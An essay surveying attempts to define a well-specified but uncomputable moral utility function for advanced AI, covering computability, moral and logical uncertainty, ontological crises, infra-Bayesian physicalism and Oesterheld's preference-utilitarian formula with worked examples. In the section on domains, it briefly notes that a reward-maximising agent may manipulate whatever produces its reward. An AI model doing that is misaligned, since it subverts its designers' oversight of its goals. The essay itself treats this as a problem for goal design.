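# Specifying a well-defined but uncomputable utility function under moral and logical uncertainty

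## What it means for a goal to be well defined but not computable

A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could be, with higher numbers for better worlds. Decision theorists use these functions to describe the goals of a person or machine. Some researchers who study the goals of future AI systems have tried to write down a utility function that covers everything of moral importance, including every being whose welfare counts. Nobody expects to calculate its values, because the function ranges over complete physical histories of the universe and parts of it depend on unanswered ethical questions. But a formula can define a value exactly even when no one can find out what the value is. Since 2012, Paul Christiano, Caspar Oesterheld, June Ku, Vanessa Kosoy, and Tamsin Leake with Julia Persson have all proposed definitions that rely on this.

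### Utility and expected utility

Most choices involve uncertainty, and for uncertain choices a mere ranking of outcomes is too little to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why with an umbrella. Someone about to take a long walk thinks that rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if one does A:

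EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Taking it has only 4, so the walker should leave it.

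So the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter. The zero point and the unit don't, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no choice. This makes a moral goal harder to define by formula, since the definition has to determine both which of two worlds is better and how much better it is, compared with the gap between any other two.

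### Defining, computing and estimating

The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives an example of a number that is easy to define but hard to compute, the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition is complete, and exactly one number satisfies it. In principle, a program could compute that number by testing every whole number below the bound and counting the primes, and it would eventually finish. But the bound has about 3.8 × 10^29 decimal digits. Even the faster known methods of counting primes are far too slow, and all the storage on Earth could not hold the answer.

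Mathematicians can nevertheless estimate n very accurately. By the prime number theorem, the number of primes below a large x is roughly x divided by its natural logarithm. About one in every 8.8 × 10^29 whole numbers below this bound is therefore prime, and the resulting estimate of n is off by only about one part in 10^30. But an accurate estimate of a value can be useless for answering other questions about it. For example, nobody can do better than a coin flip at guessing whether n is even or odd.

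Moral philosophers draw a related distinction between a criterion of right, which fixes what one ought to do, and a decision procedure, which is a way of working that out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates choice under ignorance with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth +100, death −100 and relief +90, then B and C each have an expected utility of 0, and A has 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best. An agent that can't evaluate its own utility function is always in Jill's position. It acts on estimates, and it may have good reason to pass over the option with the highest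 true value.

A definition that nobody can compute can still be useful, because it can specify what a practical method should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) illustrate this with chess in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as laying out the whole tree of possible moves and reasoning backwards from the final positions. No computer can build that tree, but the description made clear what practical chess programs approximate. Edgar Allan Poe, writing in 1836 without such a description, had argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. The analogy is fair up to a point, but chess programmers could always play the game out and see who won, while a moral utility function has no final score against which to check the approximations.

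### Computable, intractable and uncomputable

The prime count n is *intractable*, meaning that it is computable in principle but would take more computation than any physical computer could perform. An *uncomputable* function is one that no program can compute for every input, even in principle. For example, every computer program either eventually stops or runs forever, but it follows from Alan Turing's work of 1936 that no single program can correctly determine which for every program. Running a program settles the question if it stops, but a program that is still running after a billion years might run forever or might stop later.

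Any given program either halts or doesn't, so there is a one-line program that correctly prints "yes" or "no", though we may not know which one-line program it is. Uncomputability is a property of the general rule over infinitely many cases. A utility function is therefore computable only if a single program can compute its value in every possible world.

A utility is a real number and may have infinitely many decimals, so a definition of computability can't require a program to print it in full. In the usual definition, which Abram Demski uses in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an infinite string of bits completely describes a world. The utility function U is computable if some program, given that string and any margin of error above zero, prints a fraction within that margin of the world's utility and then halts. If such a program exists but would need more time or memory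 than any physical computer could provide, U is intractable. U is uncomputable if every program runs forever or prints a wrong number for some world and some margin.

A program that halts has read only finitely many bits, so a computable utility can't hinge on the whole of an endless future. Demski's example is a button. Pushing it on any day, however late, is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. Write each history as a string with a 1 on the day of the push. A program can scan the string and print 10 when it finds a 1. On the string that is all zeros it scans forever, and it can't safely give up early, because the push might come on the next day. So here is a function that takes one sentence to define, has an exact value in every case, and is uncomputable. (It is a mild case, and uncomputability comes in degrees: a program that guesses −10 until it sees a push is eventually right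 about every history.)

In her review of Demski's essay, Vanessa Kosoy doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and points out that the theory of rational agents with computable ones is far from finished. Her objection is a fair reply to the button example. The moral case is different, and I think more so because nobody sets out to make a moral goal uncomputable.

 The property comes in with the tools that the definitions use, and the universal prior, described below, is the main one.

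### Logical uncertainty, moral uncertainty and the universal prior

Soares and Fallenstein describe a box with one chute going in, two chutes coming out, and a Rube Goldberg machine inside. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can't tell where a ball will come out, which is ordinary uncertainty. Someone with the full blueprint may still be unable to tell, because the machine is too complicated to trace. This is *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Standard probability theory can't represent it, because the theory assumes a reasoner who sees every consequence of each hypothesis. Uncertainty about whether n is even or odd is purely logical. An agent with an uncomputable utility function would have this kind of uncertainty even if it knew every physical fact. Logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to unproved statements,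 is one attempt to constrain the agent's guesses.

*Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about what is valuable, including which beings count and how much. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is 49% confident that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and could do something that would help a human very slightly but harm those animals massively. The act is permissible on the view the person finds more likely, but it still seems reckless. This intuition motivates averaging an option's value across moral theories, weighted by one's confidence in each.

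*Moral uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, models a morally uncertain agent as one with an uncertain utility function, and requires that some conceivable observation could resolve the uncertainty. Suppose the right function is U₁ if a coin in a sealed box came up heads and U₂ if it came up tails, and an explosion has since destroyed the box and the coin. An agent that sees no way of ever finding out how the coin landed will act as if its utility function were the average of U₁ and U₂.

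Including a procedure for settling moral questions in the goal's definition opens those questions to evidence and reasoning. If the procedure settles whether the animals count, doubt about whether they count becomes doubt about what the procedure would output. This turns moral uncertainty into logical uncertainty, plus ordinary uncertainty about any physical facts the procedure uses. It does not show whether the procedure is the right way to decide moral questions.

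The *universal prior* comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on prediction. It treats every computable process as a hypothesis about where the data come from, and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose the data so far are 01010101. A program that prints 01 forever fits these data, and so does one that prints 01 four times and then only 1s. If the second program is ten bits longer, it gets 1/1024 of the weight of the first, so the prior strongly favours the first, whose next bit is 0. Computing the prior exactly requires knowing which programs will ever print the required bits and which will run forever without doing so, which is again a halting question. A goal defined using this prior will usually be uncomputable for the same reason.

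### Why write down a goal that nobody can evaluate

The obvious alternative is a short formula such as "maximise pleasure". In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) test such formulas on an imaginary "Golem Genie", a very powerful being that enforces whatever moral principles it is given, completely literally, throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience. It painlessly kills everyone if told to minimise human suffering. If told to satisfy human desires, it probably rewires people to be fully satisfied lying quietly on the ground, because that is easier than building a utopia.

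Muehlhauser and Helm themselves call these stories intuition pumps. The evidence is that readers recoil from an imagined world, and a committed hedonist may not. Three bad formulas also don't prove that every short formula is bad. But the three fail for the same reason. A strong optimiser will sacrifice anything the formula leaves out whenever doing so produces a little more of what the formula counts. To prevent this, the definition has to leave out very little, and nobody knows how to list everything that matters.

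Christiano avoids the list through indirect normativity, which defines a goal by the process that would determine it. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, he says that his own utility function probably has no simple specification, and that he certainly doesn't know one. He would therefore define the utility of a world w as how good he would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) had already given a formal version, which was to his knowledge the first precise goal that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences if pursued without restriction. He did not think it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The drawback of this approach is that evaluating the function exactly would require the verdict of a deliberation that nobody will ever carry out.

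*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that this merely postpones the difficulty, since philosophers disagree about how to do ethics as well as about its conclusions. That seems right, but a postponed disagreement may still be better than a wrong answer that nobody can revise, though only if the definition specifies what it appears to specify.

### Five tests

A specification of this kind can fail in several largely unrelated ways, so it needs a separate test for each.

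1. Does every term have a definition? "Maximise the welfare of all persons" fails at "welfare" and again at "persons". Christiano's one-line formula fails too, until someone writes down who reflects, for how long and under what conditions.

2. Does a single finite value exist for every world? A sum of welfare over an infinite universe may be infinite, or may swing back and forth without settling. "The number that this program outputs" picks out nothing if the program never stops. There is a more basic worry as well. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) argues that utility functions run into trouble when several independent objectives matter and none reduces to another, and connects this with impossibility theorems that ethicists have proved. An author can always force a number out by stipulating default values and exchange rates, but each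 stipulation is then a moral choice that needs its own defence.

3. Does the definition survive a change in physics? Soares and Fallenstein take the goal of making as much diamond as possible, with diamond specified as an arrangement of atoms. An agent whose model of the world contains atoms can look for that arrangement. If its best model becomes a quantum-mechanical one, somebody has to say what in the new model counts as an atom, or the goal no longer refers to anything.

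4. Can an agent form justified estimates of the value? The prime count shows how far this can come apart from computing it. Estimates of n are excellent for its size and useless for its parity, so the test has to concern the differences that matter to the agent's choices. A goal that hangs on the coin in the destroyed box is well defined and gives the agent nothing to investigate.

5. Does the goal still pick out good outcomes when a powerful agent optimises it hard? "Maximise pleasure" might pass the other tests, given a good enough theory of pleasure, and fail here. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises the same worry about near misses, by way of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise for the measure. If reflection arrives at a function U′ that is close to the true U, maximising U′ may still lead somewhere very different,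 because a search through all possible worlds is drawn to the ones that U′ overrates. Errors of estimation do the same damage. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one that it has overestimated, even if the definition behind the estimate is perfect.

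## Choosing what the utility function ranges over

A utility function needs a domain, the set of things it assigns numbers to. Complete histories of the physical world are the obvious choice for a moral goal. Designers of theoretical agents have also used the agent's own observations, the histories of all computable universes, and events such as "it rains tomorrow".

To see the differences, suppose Nora lives in a sealed station that sends nothing out. A distant agent has a switch that toggles her heating on and off, but will never receive any sign of whether she is warm. A goal that covers everyone whose welfare counts should assign a higher number to Nora being warm than to her being cold.

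### What each domain can express

A function of observations can't do this, because the agent's observations are the same whether Nora is warm or freezing. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, has this kind of goal, since it tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. Adding the agent's actions to the domain helps only a little. The function could then reward flipping the switch, but it would give the same reward if the wire to the station had broken. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc notes one advantage of using observations, that the set of possible observation sequences stays the same however much the agent's physics changes. He still finds the approach unsatisfactory, because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the agent's designers want, and the agent may seek to manipulate whatever produces it.

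A utility function over complete world histories can assign different values to a history in which Nora is warm and one in which she is cold. But its input is a physical description, perhaps a list of particle positions, so its definition must include a way to identify a person in that list and determine whether she is warm.

The domain can be widened further to include the history that any program generates, whatever laws the program follows. A new theory of physics is then a program the domain already included, and the goal can cover people in universes that have no causal connection with this one. But the function must then identify Nora in the output of every possible program, including programs that generate nothing like particles or space.

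This domain also has a technical gap, because it leaves out any universe that contains the ideal agent itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the agent's hypotheses cover every universe that a program can approximate from below, including all the computable ones, but no program can approximate the agent in that way. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a repair by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They gave the hypothetical universes access to a "reflective oracle", which puts the agent and its universes at the same level of uncomputability. The gap is mostly a problem for ideal theory, since any machine engineers could build is computable and fits inside a computable universe.

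If the utility function ranges over events, it assigns a number to "Nora is warm" without anyone having to evaluate a whole world first. Whether that is progress depends on what gives the sentence its meaning.

### Detectors inside the function

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski points out that if the universe consists of quarks and utility depends on beauty or consciousness, the utility function must contain a detector for beauty or consciousness, because its only input is the arrangement of quarks.

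Such detectors are hard to write even for trivial goals. *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* uses the example of a person having coffee. Requiring the atoms of the person's body to be close to a mixture of atoms with the composition of coffee would be a terrible definition, and it isn't clear how to start on a better one. The essay compares the task to defining "cat" as a formal property of pixels, which no researcher in image recognition would attempt. Stating the goal in English doesn't help, because the machine would need a way to turn English into a formal goal and a reason to pursue the result, and "do what this sentence means" is harder to formalise than having coffee.

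Consciousness is even harder to specify, because people who agree about every atom in Nora's station might still disagree about whether a given animal or machine there feels anything. A detector for warm human bodies would count a corpse in a heated room and miss a mind running on a computer. Any detector defined in terms of atoms also stops working when the agent's best physics no longer contains atoms, as happened with the diamond goal described earlier.

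### Carrying a utility function from an old model to a new one

De Blanc calls such a change an ontological crisis and proposed a mechanical method for handling it. His models have finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the new state produces a sensor reading. For the old model, let T₀ˣ be the table of transition probabilities for action x and A₀ the table of sensor probabilities. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the corresponding tables for the new model.

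The method looks for a map φ that sends each new state to an old state, or to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the expected old utility of whatever φ sends it to. To find φ, the method also introduces a map ψ in the other direction and chooses the pair that minimises

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse prediction of the first. The product ψT₀ˣφ translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of action x there, and translates the result back. With a good pair of maps, this result matches the new model's direct prediction for every new state and action.

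Suppose Nora's station has a lamp outside after all, green when she is warm and red when she is cold. The agent's old model has only two states, warm with utility 1 and cold with utility 0. Flipping the switch moves her from one state to the other, and waiting changes nothing. The agent then learns that when Nora is cold, she is equally likely to shiver in misery or fall into a painless torpor until the heating returns. The best map between the old model and the new one is the natural one.

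| New state | Lamp | Old state under φ | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Green | Warm | 1 |
| Shivering | Red | Cold | 0 |
| Torpid | Red | Cold | 0 |

In the other direction, ψ sends "cold" to shivering or torpid with probability 1/2 each. Errors arise only when the agent waits during a cold spell. In the new model, a shivering Nora is certain to go on shivering, but the detour through the old model gives this a probability of only 1/2. This adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the score. Torpor adds the same amount, for a total of about 1.39, and no other pair of maps scores lower.

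So the method finds a unique answer here, but a questionable one. Most people would want to distinguish misery from painless sleep once they knew about the difference. The translation gives both the same utility, because every new utility is an average of old ones and the old model had only one number for "cold".

Suppose the lamp is removed, so that the sensor reading is always the same, and the new physics has two states, X and Y. Flipping the switch exchanges them and waiting preserves them, as in the old model. One map sends X to "warm" and Y to "cold", and another does the reverse. Both reproduce every prediction perfectly and score zero, yet they give opposite utilities, and an agent that chose the wrong one would work to keep Nora cold. Averaging the two maps gives X and Y a utility of 1/2 each, so the agent would stop caring which state she is in.

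De Blanc's first requirement makes this unavoidable, because it says φ must depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of states. A term for the agent's current beliefs could break the tie if the agent already thought Nora was probably warm, but his score has no such term. The failure is awkward because it affects people the agent can't observe, and they were the reason for not defining utility over observations.

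De Blanc tested the method on a corridor that an agent believed had four squares and then discovered had five. The agent's goal was to stand at the right-hand end. A simple search from random starting points found several local optima. The best of ten runs matched the ends to the ends and split the middle square about evenly between the two inner squares of the old corridor. This mapping preserved the goal, but the test was easy because both ends of the corridor have distinctive sensor readings. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large models.

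### Demski's alternative to worlds

Demski thinks the trouble starts earlier, with a picture of rational agents that he calls *reductive utility*. In this picture, an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, and its preferences are a computable function from those configurations to numbers. He admitted in the comments on his essay that he had bundled separate points into a false dichotomy for illustration, and one can drop computability without giving up the rest. But starting from complete physical worlds still leaves no room for moral facts beyond the physical ones. Once the physical description is complete, any remaining doubt about utility must be about what follows from it.

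His alternative starts from whatever the agent can think about. Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed the framework in the 1960s. It takes a collection of events, closed under "and", "or" and "not", and gives each possible event a probability P and a desirability Des. The events can be about chairs and people as directly as about quarks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Bolker's theorem assumes that every event divides into finer ones, for instance according to how some coin would land. No event is then maximally detailed, so the framework contains no worlds.

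The central rule is averaging. If A and B can't both happen, "A or B" can't be better than both or worse than both. In numbers,

Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the agent gives "Nora is shivering" a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of −10, and "Nora is torpid" a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of −2. Then "Nora is cold" has a desirability of (0.3 × −10 + 0.1 × −2) / 0.4 = −8.

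This handles the discovery about torpor better than de Blanc's method does. The agent can keep −8 for "cold", split the event into shivering and torpor, and value them differently. But the rule doesn't determine those values. The average is also −8 if both are valued at −8, or if shivering is valued at 0 and torpor at −32, which would make the painless sleep far worse than shivering.

The framework also suits an agent that is itself part of the world. In Leonard Savage's older theory, acts are functions from states of the world to consequences, and the agent has to rank all such functions, however absurd. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey and Bolker require no such rankings, and they treat "I flip the switch" as an event like any other, with its own probability. However, the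 same preferences may fit several pairs of probability and desirability functions, and these pairs may even differ on which of two events is more likely. This is a serious problem for someone trying to infer a person's values from her choices, but much less so for a designer who writes down both functions directly.

In her review of the essay, Kosoy agrees that the change of ontology is a real problem but says that the framework "only offers some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent constructs its propositions and how observations change their desirability, and include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. Demski hopes that logical induction can do this, but Kosoy thinks he hasn't shown that it can. The arbitrary split of −8 supports her view. With events, the agent doesn't have to evaluate whole worlds, but "Nora is suffering"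 still needs a meaning. If that meaning comes from concepts the agent happens to have learned, the goal is only as well defined as those concepts.

### Computations as the domain

Kosoy's own answer, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps a utility function but defines it over computations instead of physical states. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), first consider a fix close to de Blanc's, in which every physical hypothesis comes with a map from its states to the things the agent values. They reject it because their agent favours hypotheses with short descriptions, and the map makes some absurd laws short to describe. Once a hypothesis contains a map that picks out paperclips, adding a law that doubles a basic constant of physics whenever all paperclips are red takes only a few more bits. The agent would therefore take such laws far too seriously.

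Their construction avoids the map in four steps.

1. Fix a finite list of programs. A "computational universe" assigns an output to every program on the list. An agent that hasn't worked out 7 × 9 regards several computational universes as possible.
2. Let each hypothesis choose its own set of physical states and describe how they depend on the outputs of the programs. One hypothesis can use atoms and another quantum fields. The agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions, with no weighting among them, and it judges each policy by the distribution under which that policy does worst.
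3. Apply a formula called the bridge transform, which works out what the physical facts reveal about the programs. If those facts are compatible with only one output for 7 × 9, the universe runs that computation somewhere, perhaps in a calculator or in someone's head. If they are compatible with several outputs, nothing physical depends on the answer, and the universe doesn't run it.
4. Define a loss, which is utility with the sign reversed, as a function of which programs run and what they output.

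The loss is no longer defined over physical states, so a new theory of physics changes the agent's beliefs about which programs are running but not its goal. Nora is represented by a program that computes what her mind does in a warm room, and the agent can care whether the universe runs that program even if it never observes her.

The approach makes the large philosophical assumption that a simulation of a thing is as good as the thing. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy accepts that such an agent can't prefer a quantum world that simulates a classical one to a classical world that simulates a quantum one. It also can't care how many copies of something exist. She argues that no clear line separates two servers running the same program from one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. If the agent's goal is moral, a thousand identical lives therefore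 count as one, which many people would dispute.

### The monotonicity principle

In the original theory, the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a finer description of physics might always reveal it running at some smaller scale. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it gains nothing from wanting a program not to run. Kosoy calls this consequence the most controversial part of the theory.

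Suppose the loss is 10 if the universe runs "Nora shivering" and 0 otherwise. Whatever the agent does, that program might be running somewhere, so the worst-case loss is 10 for every policy and the agent has no reason to turn on the heating. If the loss is instead 0 when "Nora warm" runs and 10 when it doesn't, turning on the heating guarantees a loss of 0, so the agent turns it on.

Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more programs never increases the loss. The agent may prefer a warm Nora to a shivering one, but it must rank a shivering Nora at least as high as no Nora. No world can be worse than an empty one, and adding a separate world full of misery never makes things worse. This rules out many ordinary ethical views, including any on which some lives are so bad that it would be better if they had never begun.

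Kosoy and Appel agree that people seem to have coherent preferences that the principle forbids. They find it most plausible that humans aren't perfect physicalists, and that a theory of human values must allow for this. They also suggest that the formalism may be wrong, that a preference for death over a terrible life may express a belief in an afterlife, or that one should simply accept the principle. The afterlife idea fits the moral case badly, because someone can think it would be better if a tortured animal had never existed without believing that the animal has an afterlife.

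*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later revision that credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the principle by replacing the bridge transform with a "conservative" version. Roughly, this version keeps only the possibilities in which the universe runs no more programs than the hypothesis requires. An agent can now be confident that "Nora shivering" isn't running, and it can act to prevent it from running.

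The repair loses a property of the original theory, in which narrowing a hypothesis could only narrow the conclusions about which programs run. A footnote in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a counterexample for the new version, with one physical state and two computational universes. If the agent is completely ignorant, the conservative transform implies that physics and computation have no connection, so nothing is running. If the agent then rules out one of the two computational universes, the transform implies that the computation is running, which the earlier conclusion had excluded.

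Kosoy and Appel considered a repair much like this in 2021. They called it cheap and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. We still don't know whether it does, because neither version has a theory of learning that would show how well such an agent performs. The 2025 essay calls this lack the biggest remaining hole. Nobody appears to have published a further revision by October 2026.

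The revised theory is more promising for a moral goal because it can at least express the wish that someone should not suffer. It still needs a detector, but for programs instead of arrangements of atoms. Kosoy and Appel work through the example of an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows simple rules. A glider is a small moving pattern with an exact definition, but nobody has a comparable definition of a person.

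## Finding every entity with preferences in a physical description

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) looks for moral patients (beings whose welfare or preferences matter for their own sake) without first defining what a person is. His formula estimates how strongly every arrangement of matter in a world appears to want each possible thing, then adds up how far the world's history fulfils all these apparent wants.

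The result is a version of preference utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one that fulfils preferences most in total. The economist John Harsanyi and others had already formalised utilitarianism, but they began with a list of agents and their utility functions, which a physical description does not contain.

### A world of cells

Oesterheld works with cellular systems, which generalise grids like the Game of Life. A cellular system is a triple (C, S, d):

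- C is a countable set of cells.
- S is a finite set of states that a cell can be in, such as on and off.
- d is a rule that takes the state of the whole world and returns its next state.

A *space* is any finite set of cells, and a *structure* assigns a state to every cell in a space. A *history* h gives the state of the whole world at times 0, 1, 2 and so on. A structure can be a person at one instant, but also the left half of a rock or three cells far apart. Oesterheld chose this setting because it is simple, and someone would have to translate the formula into real physics before it applied to us.

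### Reading goals off structures

Suppose biologists discover an odd organism and want to know what it wants. They could put it into different environments and watch how it changes them. If the value of some utility function u goes up wherever the organism is, then u may describe something it wants. But entropy goes up almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so rising entropy is poor evidence that the organism wants entropy. Some candidate goals are also too contrived to take seriously.

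Oesterheld captures all this with Bayes' theorem. Write str@i for the fact that structure str exists at time i. Then

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i).

P(u) is the plausibility of u as a goal before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests the universal prior, which gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. The likelihood, P(str@i | u), is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wants to maximise u, and can decide what goes into those cells at time i, would pick exactly str. Given u, the likelihoods of all possible structures in any one space and time add up to 1. If thousands of structures serve u equally well, each therefore gets only a small share, which deals with the entropy case. P(str@i) is the sum of P(str@i | u) × P(u) over all utility functions, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

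The chooser is imaginary, and Oesterheld says that no "true intentions" exist behind the structure. He reverses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Oesterheld instead starts from the physical object and infers the desires that would make sense of it.

Without the time index, identical structures in the same place at different times would share a utility function over the whole history, and none of them could want its own happiness without also wanting all the others'.

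### Adding up every structure

The welfare of a structure is the utility of the actual history h, averaged over all the goals the structure might have:

U(str@i) = Σ_u P(u | str@i) × u(h).

The value of the history is the sum of this welfare over all times and all structures:

Σ_i Σ_str@i Σ_u P(u | str@i) × u(h).

The sum can diverge or depend on the order of its terms, but Oesterheld expects that it can still be used to compare many pairs of histories.

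He counts every structure because the usual criteria for moral standing, such as life, sentience and personhood, seem very hard to define as yes-or-no properties of an arbitrary physical system. He relies on the posterior probabilities to limit the influence of meaningless structures. Such a structure should get nearly all its probability on constant utility functions, which give every history the same number and so don't affect which history is better.

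Moral standing therefore comes in degrees. Brian Tomasik informally defends a similar view in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2006). He might give a thermostat's "preference" for 22.5 degrees an extremely small weight, but he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than have one mouse shiver for 30 seconds. He thinks giving thermostats any weight is less absurd than it sounds, because animals and people resemble very complicated thermostats that keep themselves within certain limits.

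Oesterheld's sum counts a wish once for every time step at which someone holds it, so a wish held for ten steps weighs ten times as much as an equally strong wish held for one. People's wishes still count after they die, because u ranges over the whole history. In one of Tomasik's examples, a dying man asks that his fortune go to his favourite grandson, and the only witness could keep quiet and give part of the money to charity. If the witness did so, the sum would count the broken wish as a loss, even though the man would never learn of it.

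The sum also includes overlapping spaces, such as a woman, her brain, parts of her brain, and the company she works for. Tomasik noticed that preference utilitarianism might extend to companies and nation states, since they also act as if they were maximising something, and that this could count the same people twice. He doesn't care about corporations apart from the people in them, but isn't sure he would still hold this view after reflection.

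The overlap even gives more weight to small creatures than to large ones. In a world of 100 cells, 2^90 spaces contain a given ten-cell creature, and 2^80 contain a given twenty-cell one. If the extra cells are irrelevant to the creature's goal, they multiply every likelihood by the same factor, and the larger structure gets the same posterior as the creature inside it. The ten-cell creature then counts 1,024 times as much as the twenty-cell one.

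### Six rocks and an agent

An invented example shows how the formula can go wrong. Suppose the only moral question in a world is whether a certain distant cell should be on or off, and there are only three hypotheses about any structure: it wants the cell on, it wants the cell off, or it is indifferent. A fulfilled wish has utility 1, and an unfulfilled wish or indifference has utility 0.

One structure looks like an agent trying to turn the cell off. The others are rocks, which are equally likely under all three hypotheses.

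| Hypothesis | Prior | Agent's likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Agent's posterior | Rock's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it on | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0175 | 0.096 | 0.35 |
| Wants it off | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.685 | 0.25 |
| Indifferent | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.0400 | 0.219 | 0.40 |

The agent contributes about 0.59 more to total welfare if the cell is off than if it is on. A rock provides no evidence, so its posterior is the same as the prior, which favors "on" by 0.10. It takes six rocks to outweigh the agent, giving a total welfare of about 2.196 if the cell is on and 2.185 if it is off.

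So the formula ranks the world higher when the cell is on, although the only structure that shows any sign of having preferences prefers it off. The rocks contribute only the prior, counted six times. A real world would contain far more than six rocks, since even 100 cells have about 1.3 × 10^30 spaces.

Oesterheld himself raises the worry that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison of histories. Because nobody can compute the formula, it is hard to find out whether they do.

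### Trying to silence the rocks

The example is somewhat unfair to Oesterheld, because a chooser who wanted the cell on would rarely pick a useless rock. Suppose the rock's likelihood is 0.01 under "on" and "off" but 0.1 under "indifferent". The posterior for indifference is then 0.87, and the lean towards "on" shrinks to about 0.022, but 28 rocks are still enough to outweigh the agent. This repair works only if each rock's lean shrinks faster than the number of rocks grows, and nobody has shown that it does.

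Another option is to give every goal and its opposite the same prior. With priors of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, a rock with equal likelihoods has no lean, and the agent's lead rises to 0.66. This change is easy and sensible, but it cancels only the structures that provide exactly no evidence. If a rock's likelihood is 0.102 under "on" and 0.100 under the other two hypotheses, 111 such rocks are enough to outweigh the agent.

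Tomasik mentions requiring a minimum level of thought, feeling or memory before a being's preferences count. In the example, a rule that counts only structures with more than 0.5 on a single non-indifferent goal would exclude the rocks and keep the agent. But it would also count a creature at 0.51 and exclude one at 0.49, and choosing the cut-off would be a moral decision that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

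He also suggests that complexity adds moral weight. That seems plausible when comparing mice with thermostats, but complexity can't mean length of description here. A random jumble of cells has the longest description of any structure its size, so gravel would count for more than mice.

A more promising repair uses Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who calculate the probability that a system is an agent. They compare two ways of describing its behaviour. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent description names a utility function and assumes that the system pursues it more or less rationally. Let M_d and M_g be the probabilities that a weighted mixture of device descriptions and a weighted mixture of agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour. Starting from even odds,

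P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe by its goal or by its mechanism. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead, has a very short goal but a very long mechanical description. Orseau and colleagues tested this comparison on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. Some of its paths better fitted an agent heading for a balloon, and others better fitted a device reacting to whatever was in front of it.

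Suppose we multiply each structure's welfare by this probability, which is 0.95 for the agent and 0.01 for each rock. It now takes 560 rocks to outweigh the agent. Longer observation could make the rock's probability much lower, so this fix improves with evidence, and it still allows moral standing to come in degrees.

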